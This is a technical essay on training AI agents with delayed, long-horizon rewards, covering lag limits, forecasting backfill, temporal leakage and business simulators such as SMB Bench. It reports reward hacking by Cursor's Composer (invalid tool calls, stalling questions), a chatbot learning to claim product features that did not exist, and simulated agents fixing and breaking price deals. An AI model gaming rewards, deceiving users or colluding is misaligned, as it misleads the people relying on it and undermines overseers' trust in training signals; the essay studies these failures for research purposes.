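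They found that the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable, η (here a learning rate, not AReaL's limit on lag), fell roughly as the inverse of the synchronization interval:

$$\eta_{\max} \propto \frac{1}{S}$$

Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 updates therefore means roughly halving the learning rate. Above the boundary, the reward eventually dropped abruptly, and the number of updates before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. A check on Qwen3-8B with an interval of 16 supported this relation. A developer who halves the learning rate of an unstable run may therefore only double the time before it fails, and a rising reward before then doesn't show that the problem is solved.

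If the inverse relation between the interval and the stable learning rate held for much longer intervals, updating more often would not let the policy change more during a long rollout. Suppose training is stable with an interval of 8 updates and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. An interval of 672 would require a rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the learning rates would add up to the same total over 672 updates as over the original 8. This is a long extrapolation from intervals like 16, and a good correction for old data might let the policy change more during each rollout.

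### The arithmetic of a two-week rollout

If the trainer updated the weights every 30 minutes, a 14-day rollout would have a lag of 672 steps (14 × 24 × 2). Taylor and Taylor (2026) report in *Scaling to Long Horizons* that their company, General Reasoning, has normally found a lag of up to eight steps acceptable. They warn that when rollouts last for weeks, staying within such a limit will require leaving processors idle.

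To keep the lag at eight updates, the developer can make only eight updates in 14 days, or one every 42 hours. That allows about 208 updates a year, compared with 17,520 at one update every half hour. If each update takes half an hour to compute, the training processors work for four hours every two weeks. Starting rollouts on different days spreads the results out evenly but does not change these numbers.

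| Rollout length | Lag at the end, with an update every 30 minutes | Updates a year with lag held to eight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 | 17,520 (limit not reached) |
| 6 hours | 12 | 11,680 |
| 14 days | 672 | 208 |
| 30 days | 1,440 | 97 |
| 395 days | 18,960 | 7 |

In the last row, one rollout covers the shop's thirty days of buying plus the year over which the owner counts profit. Seven updates a year is too few.

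Two-week rollouts may still be practical, because a model can improve in relatively few training steps. Fu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on coding problems for 80 steps and raised its benchmark score from 53.4% to 58.1%. At one step every 42 hours, 80 steps would take 140 days. The developer could also use the long gaps between steps to collect more rollouts for each update, which would make the updates less noisy but require more processors and more shops.

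The limit of eight is a rule of thumb from one company's setup. Fu and colleagues lost about one percentage point at a lag of eight with their correction. Li and colleagues found that early learning with Qwen3-8B slowed as they raised the permitted lag, most clearly at eight.

### Evolution strategies with old measurements

A different training method may tolerate far more lag. Evolution strategies (ES) add a small random change to all of a model's weights, let the changed model attempt some tasks and record its average score. After trying several such changes, the trainer moves the central weights towards those that scored well:

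$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \cdot \frac{Z_1\epsilon_1 + Z_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + Z_N\epsilon_N}{N}$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the update to the central weights, $\epsilon_i$ is a random change, $Z_i$ is its score relative to the others, $N$ is the number of random changes and α sets the step size. The method doesn't need action probabilities or a gradient. When a score is old, the trainer takes a direction that helped earlier weights and applies it to the current weights without correction.

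Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared synchronous and asynchronous evolution strategies (ES) in *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*. They trained Qwen3-4B on WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent searches for a product, picks its options and buys it. They made 200 updates, each based on 16 random changes with 16 tasks per change, then tested the model on 128 separate tasks. Synchronous ES completed 72.7% of them and asynchronous ES, with a lag of at most one, completed 71.9%, a difference of one task.

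The result was 66.4% with some scores up to 128 updates old, but half of the scores in each update were fresh and only one in sixteen was 128 updates old. A harsher test used only old scores after the first update, with the lag rising in stages to 128, and finished 3.9 points below synchronous ES.

These results are promising for long rollouts, but Hoy and colleagues ran each condition only once, on one model and one environment. The delays were artificial, since a WebShop attempt lasted at most 15 turns. GRPO also did better than ES on the same tasks, reaching 77.3% when synchronous and 82.8% with a lag of at most one. ES did more damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 80.2% to 76.0% after synchronous ES and to 66.7% after the ES run with scores up to 128 updates old. GRPO changed it by at most half a point.

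### One result after two weeks

Even if the developer solved the lag problem completely, a processor that produces 2,016 results in 14 days on ten-minute tasks would produce only one on a two-week task. If that result is only success or failure, it contains at most one bit of information about perhaps 28,000 tokens of decisions.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its two-week attempts and the developer uses GRPO with groups of sixteen. All sixteen attempts fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Every rollout then has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from 224 agent-days of work. When one attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces its mistakes along with its good decisions.

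A score with more than two values helps. If rollouts are scored by the shop's profit, a good month and a slightly better one get different scores, so a group of rollouts will rarely tie. The developer still gets only one score per rollout and waits just as long for it.

### Lengthening the timeout in stages

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine-learning research papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, and a judge model scores the code against a rubric. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which the team considered too long for end-to-end reinforcement learning. They instead stopped every rollout at a time limit and scored the code written by then, raising the limit from two hours to four and then six.

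Because the rollouts shared a time limit, they started and stopped together, and the judge received all its work at once while the processors that generated rollouts sat idle. Liu and colleagues used the idle time to start rollouts for the next training iteration and carried any unfinished ones over. Rollouts were also longer than the model's context, so they divided each one into overlapping pieces and kept the paper-reading part at the start of every piece.

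On PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers to reproduce, the average score rose at each stage:

| Training so far | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Basic imitation training | 38.63 |
| Imitation of long recorded attempts | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Liu and colleagues credit the longer limits with helping the agent handle delayed rewards. The scores fit that explanation, but each stage started from the model trained in the previous one, so some of the gain could come from extra training. Imitating recorded attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the score by 17 points, compared with under 7 for all the reinforcement learning combined.

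The time limit also determines which consequences training can reward. Under a two-hour limit, the agent gets no reward for an experiment that takes five hours, and time spent setting it up may lower the score. A six-hour limit lets the experiment finish in time to count toward the reward.

### Run length in training and in use

An agent can run for longer in use than it did in its training rollouts. After the imitation stage and before any reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues' agent worked for an average of 8.9 hours per paper when tested. Its reinforcement-learning rollouts then stopped after two to six hours.

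The run lengths that leading laboratories publish may therefore be weak evidence of how long their training rollouts last. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described long-running models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". That range describes models in use, and the post does not give a length for training rollouts. A model can work for weeks after training on much shorter attempts if it can keep track of the task, so the post does not show whether OpenAI has trained on week-long rollouts.

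## Can the reward be added later, once the real outcome is known?

With reward backfilling, an agent can stop working before the outcome arrives. The household goods shop's rollout ends on day 30, and the developer scores it a year later. Forecasting is the clearest use of this method.

### Store, wait, score, update

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that runs the whole procedure daily on live events:

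1. At 20:00 the agent receives 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will fall between 84 and 85°F. It makes four attempts at each, searching the web and then giving a probability.
2. The system stores every rollout, including the searches and their results.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes.
4. It computes a reward for each stored rollout and uses GRPO to update the weights.

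The stored record should also include the probability that the policy gave each token, since these probabilities are used in importance weighting. Recomputing them later from saved model weights is less safe. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, notes that the programs used for generating rollouts and for training can compute different token probabilities for the same policy.

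With a longer lag, the developer must store more rollouts and wait longer before training can start. At 500 rollouts a day and a lag of one year, the developer would hold 182,500 unscored rollouts before the first update. After that, 500 results would arrive every day, but each would be for a rollout generated by a year-old policy.

Some outcomes never arrive. On average, Han and colleagues could not retrieve an answer for 35.65% of questions at the scheduled time, and they discarded those questions. That wastes work but does little other harm if the agent cannot affect which answers go missing. An agent running a shop can affect this, because its orders can bankrupt the shop before the year ends. If the developer dropped every shop that closed early, training would never penalize those orders.

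Han and colleagues trained three models, of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, and the errors in the models' probabilities fell. The agents could look up betting odds during their searches, so some of the gain may come from learning to find and copy them.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

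$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a port will reopen by Friday. If it reopens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays closed, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score. A model that answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

If the event's real probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$. If the port's real chance of reopening is 70%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.22 and a forecast of 70% has 0.21. The model therefore does best on average by reporting the real probability, although the worse forecast may score better on a single outcome.

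Standard GRPO undermines this property by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster near 80%. The forecasts' scores are about four times as spread out if the event doesn't happen as they are if it does. Dividing by the spread removes that difference, so cases where the event doesn't happen lose three-quarters of their weight relative to cases where it does. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the effect in large groups. By that formula, the update in this example pushes the forecasts towards about 94%, and once they get there, the target moves to about 98%.

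*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this overconfidence. The model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers mixed Chinese and English or turned into gibberish. The team added penalties for such text.

### Replaying events that have already happened

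Most forecasting studies avoid the wait by using past events. The developer picks questions that resolved after the model's training data ends, shows the model only information from before a chosen date, and scores the forecast against the known outcome. The reward still comes from a real event, but the developer can run through months of questions in a few days.

The table compares two replay studies with the live one. The second replay study, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), used the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome as the training reward but also reported Brier scores.

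| Study | Model size | Training questions | Time from forecast to outcome | Brier score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 (replay) | 14 billion | 10,000 from a betting market, 100,000 generated | varied, from a random date while the market was open | 0.215 → 0.190 on 1,265 market questions |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 (replay) | 32 billion | 5,120 generated from news | days to several weeks | 0.247 → 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus |
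| Han and colleagues (live) | 3, 4 and 8 billion | 500 a day for 8 days, before discards | about a day | fell over the eight days |

The 2025 result, which combines seven forecasts per question, was better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1 model but considerably worse than the betting market's prices, which scored 0.151. In the 2026 study, the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model scored only 0.239, so training accounts for most of the gain. Training also halved the calibration error, from 0.218 to 0.104. This error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

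Training on past questions also improves larger models. Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 of them and raised its Metaculus score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Thinking Machines reports that training was more stable with the Brier reward than with the logarithmic one, possibly because the Brier reward is bounded. A 99.9% forecast that turns out wrong receives a penalty of 6.9 under the logarithmic score and at most 1 under the Brier score.

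### How later information leaks into a replay

Replay works only if the model doesn't know what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists ways this can fail, and the first is that a model can sometimes infer the answer from the question itself. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A developer replaying resolved questions in 2025 would include it, but a model that knows the year is 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have been settled yet.

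Search can also leak later information to the model. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 resolved questions, restricting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The text of one 2016 article about North Korean missiles contained no later information, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.242 using pages without leaks and 0.108 using pages with strong or complete leaks.

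Small leaks matter because the Brier score squares the error. Suppose a model without leaked information would forecast 60% for an event that did happen, scoring 0.16. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the score improves to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that when leakage works this way, half of the leaked signal always gives three-quarters of the full benefit.

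A common check for leaks is unreliable. It compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treats better scores on the older questions as a sign that the model memorized the answers. But four of five leading models did better on older questions even when every question resolved after their cutoffs. Their training data covers the period just before the cutoff, so they forecast the weeks right after it better than later ones.

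A leak inflates the model's score in an evaluation, but in training it also reinforces the rollouts that used it, so the model may learn to search for updated pages instead of weighing evidence. The order of the training questions can cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that learns who won an election can infer who won the earlier primaries. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues therefore trained on questions in date order, and they used each question only once because repeated passes had taught the model the answers.

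Developers can reduce these leaks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes a system that retrieves only articles published at least a month before each question resolves. Ye and colleagues let their agent search only a fixed archive of dated news, and all their training forecasts are dated after the public release of the model they started from. A release date is a more reliable limit than a stated training cutoff, which can be wrong by months. *Future-as-Label* relied on the stated cutoff, and its training forecasts, which run from July 2024 to January 2025, all predate Alibaba's release of the model in April 2025. The model had the same knowledge before forecast training, so leaked knowledge alone wouldn't explain the improvement, but the training could have taught the model to use it.

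### Users' later behaviour as the reward

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains deployed models on what users do next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the simpler case, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

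$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The company reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often.

The lag is longer for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, whose users typically respond within an hour of an edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning those responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens because the signal is noisy. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error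 for these modest gains.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded rollouts with invalid tool calls, so the model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those rollouts as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to change the reward again. It caught both problems while outcomes were arriving within hours. With a one-year lag, a developer might not see the effects of such behavior until long after the model had learned it.

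Cursor expects to train on longer tasks, where users return only every few hours and judge a finished result. A delay of a few hours is still much shorter than the shop's one-year lag.

### Why a business result teaches less than a forecast

Backfilling rewards works well for forecasting because a forecast normally doesn't affect the event, so one outcome can be used to score any number of forecasts. Ye and colleagues had their agent forecast each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training reduced the agent's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score covers several possible answers and isn't comparable with the figures above.

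Past forecasting questions can be replayed because the model's forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A port reopens or stays closed whatever the model predicts. But a shop's records show only what followed the orders its buyer placed. If the agent chooses a different kettle supplier, the records don't show how many of those kettles would have failed, so the developer needs a real or simulated shop to find out.

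Real shops also give much noisier comparisons. Four forecasts of the same event are scored against the same outcome, so any difference in their rewards comes from the forecasts. Four purchasing rollouts need four shops, whose profits differ because of weather, competitors and luck as well as the agent's orders. Suppose a shop's yearly profit has a standard deviation of $15,000 from luck alone, and a better supplier adds $1,000. The developer would need about 1,800 shops using each supplier for the difference in average profit to be twice its standard error. Results are much easier to get in forecasting because thousands of questions resolve separately, although one unexpected event can affect several related questions.

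### The incentivized episode continues after the rollout

Backfilling lengthens the incentivized episode without lengthening the rollout. The shop agent places its last order on day 30, but the update depends on whether its kettles fail in month seven. By Carlsmith's definition, the incentivized episode therefore runs to the end of the year over which the owner counts profit. In a two-year training run, the episode extends that far only for rollouts that finish in the first year.

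The same applies to the live forecasters that Han and colleagues trained. Each rollout ends with a probability, but the incentivized episode lasts until the outcome is known the next day, and it includes any influence the forecast might have on the event.

A replayed event happened before the model made its forecast, so the reward depends on an outcome that the rollout could not have affected. Training on a replay therefore doesn't extend the incentivized episode to the resolution date, even if it uses the same question and Brier score as live training.

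## Can simulated months replace real ones?

A simulated shop responds to an agent's orders, as a real one does, but a simulated month lasts only as long as the agent and the computer take to work through it. The developer can therefore fit the kettle order and its late consequences into one rollout. However, the agent learns how simulated customers behave, which helps the owner only if real customers behave similarly.

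### How a simulator shortens the wait

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. Most runs took 5 to 10 real hours, and the model that lasted longest got through 222 simulated days.

A simulator removes the wait between decisions, but the agent still has to do its own work. In SMB Bench, the wholesale simulator of Bansal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra makes about 26 model calls per simulated day, and a 90-day run costs $213 at list prices. Simulating the year after the shop agent's last order would be much cheaper if a fixed rule did the buying from day 31, because the simulator could calculate that year without calling the model. The resolution lag would then shrink from a year to minutes or less.

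Simulation also removes much of the luck that makes real shops hard to compare. The developer can give four rollouts the same weather, prices and customers, so only the orders differ. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses separate random number generators for different parts of a simulated company. With the same seed, paying for market research always reveals new customer groups in the same sequence, whatever else the agent has done.

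### What the simulator has to get right

For the kettle lesson to transfer, the simulated kettles have to fail at about the right time and drive away about the right number of customers. The numbers need not be exact, though they have to be more accurate when the early gain and the later loss are close in size. In the shop example, the order gains $1,000 early and loses $22,000 later, so a simulator could understate the loss twentyfold and training would still discourage the order.

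Some simulators take their consequences from real records. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, replay a season of English Premier League football. On each matchday the agent bets at real bookmakers' odds, then sees the real results. Its reward is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll $W$:

$$r_t = \log \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}$$

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the initial one, so the agent gets a signal every matchday and the overall goal stays the same. As with forecasting questions, the replay works because a bet doesn't change the result, though very large bets would move the odds in a real market. The training seasons start in 2000, 2010 and 2020 and the test season in 2023, so a strategy also has to work after the sport has changed. As in the forecasting replays, a model that has memorized old scores could use them to bet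 in training.

Vending-Bench uses GPT-4o for the parts that real records can't provide. The model writes the suppliers' emails, drawing on information about real wholesalers, and estimates how strongly each product's sales respond to its price. A simulated supplier can answer anything the agent writes, but Chen and colleagues warn that it may also reward promises no real supplier would accept, and training could teach an agent to make them.

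CEO-Bench uses mostly explicit rules to simulate a subscription software company, which the agent runs for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. A customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum that customer accepts at the price. Research takes days or weeks to produce results, and poor service later leads to cancellations and a worse reputation. An agent can't use persuasion to get around these rules, but they include only the effects their designers thought of.

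An agent can also score well in a simulation while losing the customers it would need after the simulation ends. CEO-Bench grades the agent on its cash on day 500. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with $11.3 million after letting its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers even earlier and still more than doubled its starting cash. A real owner would have money but no business. SMB Bench discourages running down the business this way by deducting for demand lost after day 90.

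Taylor and Taylor argue that current simulations contain too few interactions with actors who have different beliefs and goals. Vending-Bench's successor includes more of these interactions. Epoch AI's summary, *Vending-Bench 2*, describes a simulated year with adversarial suppliers. In a version with competing machines, the agents can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began coordinating prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Training on profit could reward price-fixing if the simulator leaves out the legal penalties.

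| Simulator | Reported by | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, February 2025 | Backlund and Petersson | up to 2,000 messages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of $2,218 from a $500 start; one human reached $844 |
| Vending-Bench with competitors, August 2026 | Vending Times | one year | Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182 |
| CEO-Bench, mid-2026 | Chen and colleagues | 500 days | Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million; a fixed rule made $15.8 million |
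| KellyBench, April 2026 | Grady and colleagues | one football season | GPT-5.4 had the best average return, a loss of 8% |

The fixed rule in CEO-Bench had an advantage because its designers tuned its settings in the same simulator. Taylor and Taylor note that KellyBench's public leaderboard has changed since April. The field is also growing, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists five more business simulators, four of online selling and one of a supermarket.

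### SMB Bench: three versions of the same quarter

SMB Bench tests specifically whether an agent responds to delayed consequences, not just whether it runs a business well. Each morning for 90 days, the agent starts a fresh conversation with only its own notebook carried over from earlier days. It searches the business's records, compares suppliers' quotes, and orders produce for walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering accounts.

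Several of the agent's decisions have effects that are hard to see. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't show what shoppers would have bought. When the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant may order less for weeks. The agent can prevent this by switching on protection, which automatically buys missing produce at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. That uses cash the agent may need for its next orders.

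The grader calculates profit once, after the last day. It starts from revenue and subtracts the costs of goods sold, waste, operations and compensation for short deliveries, along with the expected loss of future orders.

Each of the six businesses has three versions that look identical on the first morning: a normal quarter, a customer-loss quarter and a supplier-shock quarter. Short deliveries reduce later orders in the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters but not in the normal one. In the supplier-shock quarter, the cheapest supplier also delivers late and cancels more often from day 21. Bansal and colleagues based demand, prices and shelf lives on public data and checked the workflow with people in the trade. But they chose the size of the customer loss, and they kept only delayed effects that cost a buyer who ignored them at least 0.25% of baseline revenue in four of the six businesses,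 so typical delayed effects in real businesses may do less damage.

Sixteen models each attempted the 18 quarters three times, and 859 of the 864 runs produced a valid score. The table gives average profits for some of the models. The "changed" column combines the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters.

| Buyer | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
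| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

A scripted buyer using wholesalers' usual practices made $10,795, and a program with perfect foresight made $16,923. Even the three models that beat the fixed rule finished more than $3,000 behind the scripted buyer. Claude Opus 5.5 was $650 behind the fixed rule in normal quarters and almost $8,000 behind in changed ones, so a test without delayed effects would not have shown most of its weakness.

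Comparing the matched versions also helps avoid mistaking a general habit for learning. Between days 14 and 88, Claude Fable 5.1 extended protection by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters but by 26 points in the matching normal quarters, so the 13-point rise alone is not evidence of a response to lost orders. None of the nine models studied in detail showed a clearly larger rise when customers were leaving. Two had little room for one because they already protected nearly everything by day 14.

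Agents often failed to act on what they had written. They diagnosed the customer loss in writing in 21.4% of the affected quarters but acted on that diagnosis promptly in only 3.7%. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. When Bansal and colleagues reran some episodes in the simulator with the orders that the agents' notes had called for, the quarter's value rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

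### Training from restored mornings

A simulator can return to any saved morning, so a developer can practise the end of a quarter repeatedly without paying for the beginning each time. Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, in this way:

1. They picked an archived run by a leading model and a morning between days 60 and 85.
2. The simulator repeated that run's earlier decisions to restore the business exactly as it stood.
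3. Qwen took over and played the rest of the quarter four times, with the same future random events each time.
4. Each continuation earned a reward of 1 if it finished properly with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise.

The continuations share the profit from the earlier days with the archived run, so any difference comes from later decisions. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, divided by that average:

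$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\bar{R}}$$

If only one of the four succeeds, it gets an advantage of +3 and the others get −1. As in GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same.

One group started on day 60 of a supplier-shock quarter that Gemini 4 Argon had finished with a $3,632 loss. All four continuations below inherited full customer protection.

| Continuation | Produce ordered, days 60–62 | Short deliveries afterward | Emergency purchases | Quarter's profit | Reward | Advantage |
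|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,364 kg | 19.4 kg | $1,997 | −$2,725 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 956 kg | 29.5 kg | $2,893 | −$2,883 | 1 | +1 |
| 3, switched protection off | 667 kg | 109.7 kg | $2,162 | −$3,725 | 0 | −1 |
| 4, ran out of cash | 642 kg | 60.0 kg | $3,960 | −$3,737 | 0 | −1 |

Two of the four continuations succeeded, so the average reward is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. The update makes the larger early orders more likely. It treats the third and fourth continuations as complete failures, although neither missed the target by much more than $100.

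The one-bit reward ignores the size of each profit, but it handled crashes better than dollar rewards did. A run that stopped because of a malformed command counted as a loss of $65,000. If one of four runs crashed this way and the other three each lost $20,000, comparing each run's profit with the average of the other three would give each run that finished an advantage of $15,000, even if all three did worse than the archived run. After four updates, the share of continuations that finished had fallen from 100% to 69% under dollar rewards, compared with 94% under the one-bit reward. The two recipes also differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

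The full training run made only four updates, each from 16 continuations, and cost about $606. Half of the 16 groups had both successes and failures. Starting from mornings late in the simulation kept the cost down, but no update was based on anything Qwen might have done in the first 60 days. A continuation from day 85 covers five mornings, too few for most of the customer loss to appear, so the penalty for later damage depends largely on the grader's estimate.

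### The test on an unseen business

Bansal and colleagues kept the sixth business out of training and development. At the end, they ran two versions of Qwen there, one from before training and one from after, for 12 quarters each with the same instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit, all quarters | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Normal quarters | −$4,748 | −$3,557 |
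| Customer-loss quarters | −$2,641 | −$1,578 |
| Supplier-shock quarters | −$10,564 | −$8,352 |
| Times protection was switched off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The trained model made $1,489 more profit per quarter, with a standard error of $1,133. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700, so training may not have raised profit. The change in behaviour is clearer. Both versions recognized the effects of empty shelves about 85% of the time, but the trained one protected customers much more consistently.

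The instructions for both versions recommended protecting every account from the first morning, so the model didn't have to discover that protection was worthwhile. The researchers had drawn this rule from records of the first four businesses. On the fifth business, used for development, better instructions raised the untrained model's average from −$8,599 to +$1,216, partly by preventing failed runs. Training added another $1,203, but only because one untrained run crashed and received a preset score of −$25,000. Among the runs that finished, the untrained model did better by $859, and it was selected over the trained one under the team's rule.

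Protecting customers was also expensive. On the sixth business, the trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. The trained model held less than a day's stock, but suppliers took 1.32 days on average to deliver. An instruction to sell produce before its price dropped may have encouraged it to keep so little stock.

The test therefore offers some evidence that behaviour learned on four simulated businesses carries over to another with the same underlying rules, but no direct evidence about a real wholesaler.

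### Two shortcuts that failed

The team first tried to avoid grading whole quarters by rewarding the model each morning for how well it restocked a single product, onions, after they had run out. The daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell. This is a common problem with proxy rewards, and the simulator made the cause easy to trace. Products share trucks, storage space and cash, so an order that restocks onions well can still hurt the business as a whole. Some early versions of the model ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter.

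Bansal and colleagues also trained a related model, Qwen3.6-35B, to imitate 65,235 tool calls from 44 highly profitable runs. It became much better at predicting the next token in those records. But when it took over from 24 saved mornings on day 60, it broke down in 17 of them, mostly through malformed commands, and never beat the archived run. The records contained the leading models' actions but not their private reasoning. The researchers suggest that copying long sequences of actions without that reasoning let errors accumulate. Letting the model continue from a saved morning with its own reasoning avoids this problem.

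### Showing evaluators what happens next

A simulator can also improve human feedback on advice. Usually an evaluator rates a chatbot's answer right after reading it, before anyone knows whether the advice was good. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead simulate what the user does with the advice and what follows, and ask for the rating afterward.

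They express the difference as two expected values of the user's benefit $U$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

The state $s$ describes the world, including whether the television the user is considering really has an 8K screen. The distribution $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation, and $P$ is the simulator's estimate. A chatbot can raise the first value by making the user too optimistic, but it can't raise the second that way if the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The chatbot could still benefit from simulator errors, for example by recommending products the simulator overrates.

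In the training experiments, a chatbot advised on purchases, and a larger language model played both the user and the evaluator. The real benefit to the user was scored −1 for a purchase that failed the user's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price. After training on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction score of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, but a real benefit of −0.71, because it had learned to claim features that products didn't have. Training on hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the benefit to 0.18. When the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the larger one, the benefit was still 0.12.

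Liang and colleagues then tested trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people shopping in a simulated store.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterward | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got almost the same ratings at first, so immediate feedback could hardly have told them apart. The outcome separated them clearly.

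Their mathematical argument also shows how much a simulation can miss by stopping early. If each day's benefit lies between 0 and 1 and the daily discount factor is γ, then stopping after $N$ days changes the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.98, the limit is about 27 after 30 days and 0.03 after a year, compared with a maximum possible total of 50. The limit covers consequences that come after the simulation stops, but not mistakes in what it simulates. Such mistakes were rare in the shopping experiments because the main consequence was whether a product met a stated requirement, which the store's product table already showed. A simulator for the kettle order would have to predict failures and customers' reactions over many months.

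## How can a late outcome be traced back to the decisions that caused it?

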